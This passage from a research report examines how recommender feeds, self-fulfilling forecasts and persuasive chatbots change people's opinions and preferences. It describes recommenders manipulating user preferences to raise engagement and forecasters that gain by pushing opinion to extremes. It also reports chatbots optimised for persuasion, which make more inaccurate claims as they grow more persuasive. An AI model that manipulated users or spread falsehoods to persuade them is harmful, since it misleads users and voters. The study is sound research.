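Long-term planning produced the most engaged users, but what they chose would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty largely corrected this, but it reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though it would matter to a company that sells advertising. The forecasts overrated the recommender without the penalty, but still ranked it below the one with the penalty.

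The researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledged that real users may not behave this way. A random feed is also a poor approximation of what people would see without a recommender, when they would choose for themselves or ask friends. Ashton and Franklin object to such penalties because some users welcome the change, and their objection applies here too.

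### Experiments on real feeds

The simulations show what a recommender could do if exposure changes preferences. Field experiments test whether exposure does change them, and the largest early ones found no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran trials on consenting users. In one trial, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed for three months with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first.

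Guess and colleagues found that the change led users to spend much less time on the platforms. Users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, attitudes also stayed the same when other trials in the project cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

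Those trials changed the feed broadly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted one kind of content on X, formerly Twitter. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The 1,256 people who completed the study in the summer of 2024 all saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days, the treatment groups saw the altered feed while the control groups kept their normal one.

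Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the controls, those who saw less of the hostile content ended 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more of it ended 2.5 points colder. The confidence intervals were wide (0.15 to 4.06 points for the warmer group). In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these changes had faded by the survey after the experiment.

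Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of the recent trend in the United States, but a second week would not necessarily add another three years. They measured warmth the day after the trial ended and did not test how long the effect lasted.

About three quarters of participants in this trial reported no effect on their experience of X, so as controllers they mostly failed to notice the change to their feed. The changes also had no significant effect on how often people visited X or reposted or liked posts. Training a system on engagement would therefore have done little to push it toward making users more or less hostile. But political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so such a system could still have promoted political posts, including hostile ones.

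The most informative trial so far tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some of the 4,965 who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the trial and others the chronological one, so the trial could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

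Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and their views on the war in Ukraine became more favourable to Russia. The shift on an index of all these opinions was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

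Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations, 27 per cent more from political activists and 20 per cent more conservative posts. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of the same material. If they are right, the Meta trials may have found no effect because the algorithm had already changed which accounts people followed before it was removed.

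The trial cannot rule out that the asymmetry arose because people who had chosen the chronological feed, which is not the default, respond differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still account for it. The shift also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and was measured on one platform at one time.

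### Seeing, feeling, believing and wanting

These experiments measured different things, and an effect on one is weak evidence of an effect on another.

| Trial | What people saw | What they felt | What they believed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: algorithm off | More political and untrustworthy content | No detected change in polarisation | No detected change | No detected change |
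| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts cut or added | 91% less hostile content, or 23% more | Warmth towards the other party moved by 2 to 2.5 points; anger and sadness changed briefly | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | More activists and conservative posts, less news | No change in hostility between parties | More conservative views on Trump and Ukraine | More conservative policy priorities, and more conservative accounts followed |
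| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | More news | No change | No change | No change |

The two findings in the last column for switching the algorithm on come closest to reference influence. A policy priority is something a person wants from government. Following an account is a standing instruction to the feed, so here the recommender changed the instructions its users gave it.

Neither finding proves that users' tastes changed. Someone who starts following an activist may always have liked that kind of post and only just discovered the account. Someone who sees many posts about crime may give crime higher priority because they now believe it is more common, while caring about safety as much as before. None of these trials measured whether users changed their standard for a good feed, which is the change the four simulations were about.

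### Small effects or short trials

A sceptic can point out that these effects are small or absent, even though the researchers changed feeds substantially. If political attitudes don't change after months without the algorithm, recommenders seem to have little power over what people want. The usual reply is that a trial lasting weeks or months will miss changes that take years. It will also miss society-wide changes, because it alters the feeds of a few people while their friends, newspapers and politicians carry on as before.

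The averages that Gauthier and colleagues report weaken the point about time, because they suggest that the effect of X's algorithm did not keep building up. If it had, people who had used the algorithm before the study should hold much more conservative views than people who had just spent seven weeks on it. The Trump investigations were unacceptable to 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who had newly switched to the algorithm and 23.4 per cent of those who had used it all along. For opposition to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the figures were 33.4, 40.9 and 41.0 per cent, in the same order.

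After seven weeks, new users had thus moved to about where existing users already were. This looks more like a single lasting shift than a steady drift. Users were not randomly assigned to the new and existing groups, however. Existing users were younger and less likely to have a degree, and X had also changed owners less than a year earlier. Still, the claim that small effects add up year after year needs evidence, and the brief changes in anger and sadness in Piccardi and colleagues' trial suggest that they don't.

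The point about society is stronger, because no trial of this design could detect an effect on society as a whole. When a platform changes the feed for everyone, politicians and publishers learn which posts now spread and write more of them. The new posts then reach people on the chronological feed too, and even people who never use the platform. A trial that compares two groups of users within that society measures only the difference between them, so it misses any change they share. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether change more of what reaches them, and Gauthier and colleagues note that quitting Facebook for a time in 2018 reduced political polarisation. But those people still lived among users, so the platform could still affect them indirectly.

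Researchers would need to randomise whole communities and follow them for years to tell which of the two views is right. They could take 200 towns and give a new ranking algorithm to 10 per cent of users in half of them and to 90 per cent in the other half. Comparing users with and without the algorithm within each town would measure its direct effect, as existing trials do. The effect on society would appear if people without the algorithm in the 90 per cent towns came to differ from those without it in the 10 per cent towns. If the sceptic is right, that gap would stay near zero and the direct effect would stop growing early. Even this design would understate effects that reach the whole country, because national politics influences every town.

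Such a trial should include people who have never used an algorithmic feed, because the feed may already have changed those who have. It should also switch the algorithm off for some users after a year or two to see whether they change back. To find out what people want, the researchers could occasionally offer everyone the same broad selection of items, unranked and with a short description of each, and record what they choose. If the groups choose alike, the feed has changed only what reached them. If they choose differently, their beliefs or tastes have changed, and asking them factual questions would help show which.

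Independent researchers could hardly run this experiment without a platform's help. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation and had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. A platform could run the experiment at little extra cost when it next introduces a new algorithm, by randomly choosing which towns get it first.

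## Predictions that change what they predict

When a recommender predicts that a user will like a video, it puts the video near the top of the feed, which makes the user more likely to watch it. Election forecasts can also change how people vote. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a forecast can come true even when people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field that has grown from this idea, describes both papers as a reply to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself.

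Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can. A pollster may privately find that a candidate has 52 per cent support. If voters like to back a winner (the bandwagon effect), publishing that figure might raise support to 55 per cent, and publishing 55 might raise it to 57. If they prefer to help whoever is behind (the underdog effect), publishing a higher figure lowers support. To be accurate, the published figure must match the candidate's support after voters have read it.

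### Why a true public forecast can exist

Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(p) the share the candidate then receives. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the forecast comes true if R(p) = p. The argument requires R to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes support jump.

Support R(p) always lies between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p cannot be negative when the forecast p is 0 or positive when p is 1. If the difference is continuous, it must therefore equal zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1. Such a forecast, called a *fixed point*, comes true.

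Without continuity there may be no such point. For example, every possible forecast is wrong if a candidate's supporters turn out in force whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or less, giving a result of 60 per cent, but stay at home whenever it is higher, giving 40 per cent.

The proof also allows more than one fixed point. Forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent for the same candidate might each come true if published, and the pollster would then decide the winner by choosing which one to publish.

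### When the data depend on the model

Machine learning normally assumes that a model's predictions leave the data unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2021). Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such a prediction *performative*. In their framework, each model m produces its own distribution of data, D(m), once people start to use it. The model's error on those data is its *performative risk*.

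In this framework, a model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that result from releasing it, so retraining on those data gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that would result from releasing that other model instead. A developer can check stability with data collected after releasing the model, but optimality also depends on how people would have acted under unreleased models.

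Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They release a model, collect new data, fit the next model to them and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where the constants have the following meanings:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
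- β is the *smoothness* of the loss, the function that scores errors. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes by one unit.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, meaning how sharply it curves upward on either side of the best model. A sharper curve holds the best model more firmly in place.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. This guarantees convergence only if the factor is below 1, which requires people's reactions to be weak compared with how sharply the loss rises away from its best model. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Even when it converges, it reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates are small enough, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

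### A forecaster that gains from lopsided opinion

The following example is the author's own, with invented numbers. When a pollster forecasts that a share p of the public supports a proposal, actual support becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A forecast of 0.8 produces support of 0.68. If the pollster publishes 0.68 next, support becomes 0.608, and the following round gives about 0.565. The fixed point is 0.5. Each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to it, so after seven rounds the forecast is within one percentage point.

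This agrees with the theorem. Suppose the pollster scores each forecast p against one person's answer y by squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then β and γ both equal 2, and ε is 0.6, so the condition 0.6 < 1 holds and the distance shrinks to 0.6 of its previous value each time.

At the fixed point the forecast matches public support exactly, but its expected error on a single answer is as high as it can be:

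| Published forecast | Resulting support | Gap between forecast and support | Expected squared error on one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The expected error is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term measures how much individuals differ. It is largest when the public is evenly split, because guessing one person's answer is then no better than tossing a coin. The second term measures how far the forecast is from overall support. A forecast of 1 misses overall support by 20 points, but it also leads four people in five to agree, and that agreement reduces the error by more than the miss adds. A forecaster that minimised its error would therefore push opinion towards an extreme, because lopsided opinion is easier to predict.

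Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into *learning*, which is fitting the data as they are, and *steering*, which is moving the data to where errors are smaller. Suppose the pollster changes the prediction from 0.5 to 1. If the public stayed evenly split, the error would double from 0.25 to 0.50. The public's reaction lowers it by 0.30, to 0.20, so the gain from steering outweighs the loss in learning.

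Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin in which the incentive also favours exaggeration. A version with voters, using numbers chosen for this report, has one group that leans towards a proposal and another that leans equally far against it. Each group partly follows the forecast made about it. The stable forecasts are 75 and 25 per cent support, and both come true. But the forecaster does better with the optimal forecasts of about 83 and 17 per cent, which drive the groups further apart, to about 77 and 23 per cent actual support.

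Whether a forecaster would do this depends on how it is trained and scored. Ordinary retraining leads the pollster to 0.5 and keeps it there, because a forecast of 0.5 produces a tally of 0.5. A method that tries different published forecasts and keeps whichever scores best would move away from 0.5, because even a forecast of 0.6 has a slightly lower error. Researchers have developed such methods to find optimal models. Even with such a method, a pollster scored on the gap between the forecast and the final tally would stay at 0.5, where the gap is zero. But developers often score models on individual outcomes, such as whether one user clicks on one video.

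Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the data react weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. In the polling example L is 1, so the limit is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.5. With a sensitivity of 0.01, the two could differ by at most 0.01, so steering would gain very little.

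### Performative power

How much a forecaster can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. *Performative power*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe in their survey, measures this for a firm such as a digital platform. It is the largest average difference, across everyone, that the firm could make to people's data by changing its system. Each person's difference is measured against what their data would have been without the change.

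Suppose the pollster currently publishes 0.5. Publishing 1 instead would raise support from 50 to 80 per cent, and publishing 0 would lower it to 20. If everyone who switches moves in the same direction, 30 people in every hundred change their answer and the pollster's power is 0.3. If some people also switch the other way, overall support moves by the same amount but the power is greater than 0.3, because the measure includes switches that cancel out in the poll's totals.

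The survey also reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, steering people can reduce a firm's error by at most its performative power times a constant that depends on the loss. A firm with no such power can only fit its model to people as they are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a small trader who has to accept the market price, and a firm with power to a trader large enough to set the price.

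In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalised predictions increase it. Alternatives for users reduce this power, and two firms offering interchangeable services each have none of it. But the measure covers only what one firm could change while the others carry on as before. Firms with no performative power may therefore still influence users together, like the ten carmakers who together persuade a family that it needs a car.

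### What retraining settles on

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover many real systems, because it requires reactions to predictions to be weak and free of jumps. Schools, for instance, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change whether a student gets help. Work published in 2025 and 2026 removed much of this restriction.

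Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people react to them. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen. The guarantee can extend to many subgroups at once. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within fixed limits, and that predictions can change outcomes but not the personal details that go into the model. The method makes a long series of predictions, adjusting its rule to correct for past errors, and the final forecaster picks at random among the rules used. Simon's proof showed only that a true forecast exists, whereas Perdomo's also gives a practical way to find one.

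But Perdomo also showed that a calibrated forecaster can have the largest possible error. In his example, the chance of a "yes" is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 per cent, and one point below it for higher ones, so no single forecast matches the chance it produces. A forecaster that switches at random between 50 per cent and a figure just above it is right on average, but its squared error is about 0.25. Forecasting 0 or 1 would cut the error to 0.01. The pattern is the same as in the polling example, but much stronger because the chance of a "yes" follows the forecast almost exactly.

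Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extended stability to nearly any reaction, even one that also changes the personal details. They studied *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model after every new piece of data. *Regret* is the algorithm's total error minus the total error of the best single model in hindsight. For a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They proved that choosing at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced gives a stable mixture, which is as close to perfect stability as the average regret is to zero.

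This result requires randomising, because a single stable model may not exist. For example, a road might jam whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at one half or less, because drivers then flock to it, and stay clear whenever the app puts the chance higher. An app that retrains only on the latest data will forecast 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. If it instead forecasts the average of all past outcomes, starting from 0, it will forecast 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, even when a single stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable once reactions are strong.

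Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods prevent runaway feedback. This holds for the incentive to keep changing the model, but not necessarily for the people. Their result also covers data that depend on every model released so far, as when a listener's taste reflects years of recommended playlists. Here, stability means only that no fixed model would have had a lower average error over the whole period. The listener's taste could drift for as long as the system runs, as the residents' tolerance did in the high-street model.

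In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that each outcome is the sum of a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback strength b. With repeated retraining, the predictions converge to the signal divided by 1 − b. In the polling example, the signal is 0.2 and b is 0.6, so the predictions converge to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

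Suppose three towns have stable signals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With the same feedback, their forecasts settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Retraining keeps the towns in the right order but makes the differences between them two and a half times as large. Hardt proved that retraining also preserves the order when feedback is much stronger, provided that developers penalise large predictions or rescale them after each round. He argues that even if 90 per cent of a click comes from a platform's ranking and 10 per cent from an item's quality, repeated training will eventually settle on quality. At that strength, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the original error.

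The ranking can still be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others, a case Hardt's equations also cover. Suppose a careful documentary has a stable signal of 3 minutes of viewing and a feedback strength of 0.2, while a sensational clip has a signal of 2 minutes and a strength of 0.6. The documentary's predicted viewing time settles at 3.75 minutes and the clip's at 5, so the clip ranks higher, and viewers do watch it for longer.

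The stable signal anchors the predictions. Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of the training text in each round is fresh human writing, the difference between the model's writing and human writing shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers also keep all the old machine-written text, and the original collection was the size of one round's additions, about half of the difference remains after a thousand rounds. Hardt treats human writing as fixed in both cases. If people begin to write like the models, human writing is no longer a stable anchor.

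### Changed goals and changed behaviour

None of these theorems distinguishes a change in what people want from a change in what they do, because D(m) describes only the data. A performative prediction changes a goal if people come to want something different because of it. It changes only behaviour if they want the same things but act differently because the prediction has altered their beliefs, options or circumstances.

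In most of the standard examples, the prediction changes people's behaviour but not their goals. A driver who avoids a forecast traffic jam still wants the quickest way home. The bank's customer who defaults under a high interest rate wanted to repay the loan all along. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes how German job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. Someone with a high predicted risk may find work sooner as a result, which makes the prediction wrong, but their wish for a job hasn't changed.

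Election forecasts can change how people vote, with or without changing their preferences. A voter who reads that their preferred small party cannot win may vote for their second choice while still preferring the small party. Another voter may come to prefer the leading candidate because so many others do. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* defines the bandwagon effect as this second kind of change, a shift in people's preferences towards the leading candidate or the most popular policy. The equation q = 0.2 + 0.6p fits both kinds of voter equally well.

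Withdrawing the forecast would help to separate tactical voters from converts. If the pollster announced before polling day that the figures were wrong and the race was open, a tactical voter would go back to the small party. A convert who had come to like the leading candidate for other reasons would stay. A voter who had taken the candidate's popularity as evidence of competence might also go back, which would suggest that the forecast had changed a belief more than a goal.

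The answer also depends on whose goal we mean. A government takes its instructions from votes and cannot see the preferences behind them. If a forecast leads enough people to vote tactically, it changes the aim the government receives, even though no voter wants anything new. The forecast then has reference influence over the government but not over the voters.

### Accuracy as evidence

In the polling example, an accurate forecast does not show that the pollster described what people wanted without changing it. At the fixed point, the pollster forecasts 50 per cent support for the proposal and 50 per cent of people support it. The equation does not specify the no-influence baseline, which is how many people would have supported the proposal had the pollster published nothing. If the baseline is 50 per cent, the forecast did not change overall support, but if it is 30 per cent, the forecast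 added 20 points. The published forecast, the result and the error are the same in both cases.

More detailed checks of accuracy do not reveal whether a forecaster has influenced the outcomes. Perdomo's forecasters can pass a large set of statistical tests for differences between predicted and actual outcomes because the outcomes have moved to match the predictions. Someone who saw only the data might conclude that such a forecaster was simply very good and had no influence.

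A forecaster with a poor record may still have been successful and influential. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients are likely to die. If doctors respond to a high risk by replacing life-saving treatment with comfort care, the patient may die because of the prediction, which then counts as correct. The other predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. If a high risk prompts a follow-up visit that keeps the patient well, the prediction counts as an error, although it led to the outcome the hospital wanted.

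A trial on a small group can mislead in a similar way. Rodemann and colleagues study a model whose developers test it on a small group, which reacts to its predictions, before releasing it to everyone. In the worst case, the test group's reactions confirm the predictions but the wider population's reactions make them wrong. Their limits on the model's error also become weaker as more people respond to its predictions, so a forecaster learns less reliably about a population as it changes that population more.

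Allowing for people's reactions makes a forecast more accurate but doesn't remove its influence. Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute, which the philosopher Khosrowi set out, between those who welcome performative effects that serve good ends and those who want modellers to predict the effects and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither position satisfactory, because the first can damage a model's credibility and the second gives up possible benefits. The second also offers less protection than it may seem to, because the corrected forecast still influences people. A pollster who corrects for the bandwagon effect will publish 50 per cent and be right, even if only 30 per cent would have supported the proposal without the poll.

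Influence is easier to detect while the forecasts are still changing. Hardt showed that three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback if it is constant. In the polling example, the forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.68 and then to 0.608. The second fall is 0.6 times the first, and 0.6 is the strength of the feedback. Once the forecast reaches 0.5, it stops changing, so this ratio can no longer be calculated.

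Someone would then have to disturb the forecast, as Powers' observer had to disturb a person's surroundings to find out what that person was trying to maintain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that suitably randomised predictions can reveal a forecaster's effect on outcomes, but data from a smooth and fully predictable forecaster generally cannot. The pollster would have to give randomly chosen voters different figures, knowing that most were wrong.

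## How AI shifts political opinion, in conversation and between people

A chatbot can answer each voter's own objections, whereas a published forecast gives every voter the same figure. In experiments, conversations with chatbots lasting about ten minutes have moved political opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, and a third or more of the change remained a month later. AI can also affect opinion by editing or explaining what people write to one another. Researchers have measured how such editing changes posts, but have only simulated its effect on a whole population.

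### What persuades people in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three UK experiments with almost 77,000 completed surveys. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for one side of one of 707 issues, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

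Compared with the control group, people who talked to a model moved 9.4 points towards its side on average. People who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that talking to GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word argument it wrote moved opinion by 6.1 points.

Tailoring arguments to each person made little difference here, although many people fear that AI will persuade this way. Giving models a participant's earlier answers, and in some cases details such as age, gender and party, added only 0.43 points on average. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. The later stages of training mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size.

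The researchers also optimised directly for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a program to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The program that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model did not achieve this alone. This system was optimised to change people's minds, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' example changing Bob's views was only a way to raise an approval score.

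Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing it to reframe the argument in terms of other moral values was less effective than the instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

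That figure helps explain the largest effects. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Models in those conditions made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about five of the 6.5 extra points. The link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation, since the researchers varied the instructions and training but did not set the number of claims.

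More persuasive models also made more mistakes. A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, rated 16 per cent of claims inaccurate in the average condition and 30 per cent in the most persuasive ones. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the mistakes may occur because a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable facts.

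### Chatbots against debaters and advertisements

If the number of facts matters so much, AI should have an advantage over people, who type more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

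| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before coaching, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A platform could therefore remove that lead by capping the length and speed of a chatbot's replies.

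A chatbot under such a cap would still persuade as well as a coached champion, and it could talk to many people at once. Human persuaders are expensive by comparison. The professional canvassers in a later part of the study earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation.

Chatbots have become more persuasive relative to political advertising as models have improved. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Across three issues, the average difference in persuasive effect was a thousandth of a percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models, which were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

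Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees with the UK experiments on tailoring but not on interaction. Interaction may help mainly when it lets the model supply more facts, which would explain why only some designs show a benefit.

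### Arguing for a candidate

Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) describe experiments, run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which more than 5,800 people talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US experiment, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

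The researchers also asked roughly 500 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. A chatbot raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, PsyPost reports. A few new facts could make more difference on this issue than on Donald Trump, because most voters had heard years of argument about him and probably very little about psychedelics. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this work and the UK experiments, puts the best models' typical effect on a specific issue at roughly ten points in both.

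Lin and colleagues report that even the smaller effects on views of candidates exceeded those that researchers usually find for video advertisements. The models again relied on factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, though they were told to be truthful. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, connects this with findings that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information than left-wing users (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). If he is right, the models may have reproduced an imbalance in the text they learned from.

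### From the experiment to the electorate

Much of the effect fades. In the UK experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a nine-point shift would have shrunk to three or four points. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect remained after more than a month. Neither result shows whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect or whether, as with X's algorithm, most of the change comes early.

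A bigger doubt is whether people would have these conversations outside an experiment. The participants were paid volunteers, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the UK experiments, people could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the discussion interesting, though they had already set aside time for a survey. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call voluntary uptake a critical bottleneck.

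How far chatbots move national opinion depends on how many voters use them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 per cent of voters have one such conversation, it moves them nine points, and 40 per cent of the change lasts. Average opinion across the country then moves by 0.05 × 9 × 0.4, or 0.18 points. If the rival campaign's chatbot reaches another 5 per cent, the two effects roughly cancel. For chatbots to move a whole electorate this way, they would have to reach many more people and lean mostly in one direction.

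AI persuasion could plausibly already reach many people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. However, most everyday chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone to support a policy. The experiments measure how much a chatbot can shift opinions when told to persuade, which is probably more than it does in ordinary use.

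People may also resist persuasion once they distrust a chatbot's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other party's side. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

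Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning. The warning therefore cut persuasion by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40). The warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they had not lost interest.

A warning that appealed to party loyalty still left nearly three quarters of the effect in place. It also did some harm, because the chatbot was correcting errors and warned participants kept more of their mistaken beliefs. Telling people that a chatbot sides with the other party gives them a reason to resist everything it says, but does not help them tell true claims from false ones.

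### When AI edits or explains the message

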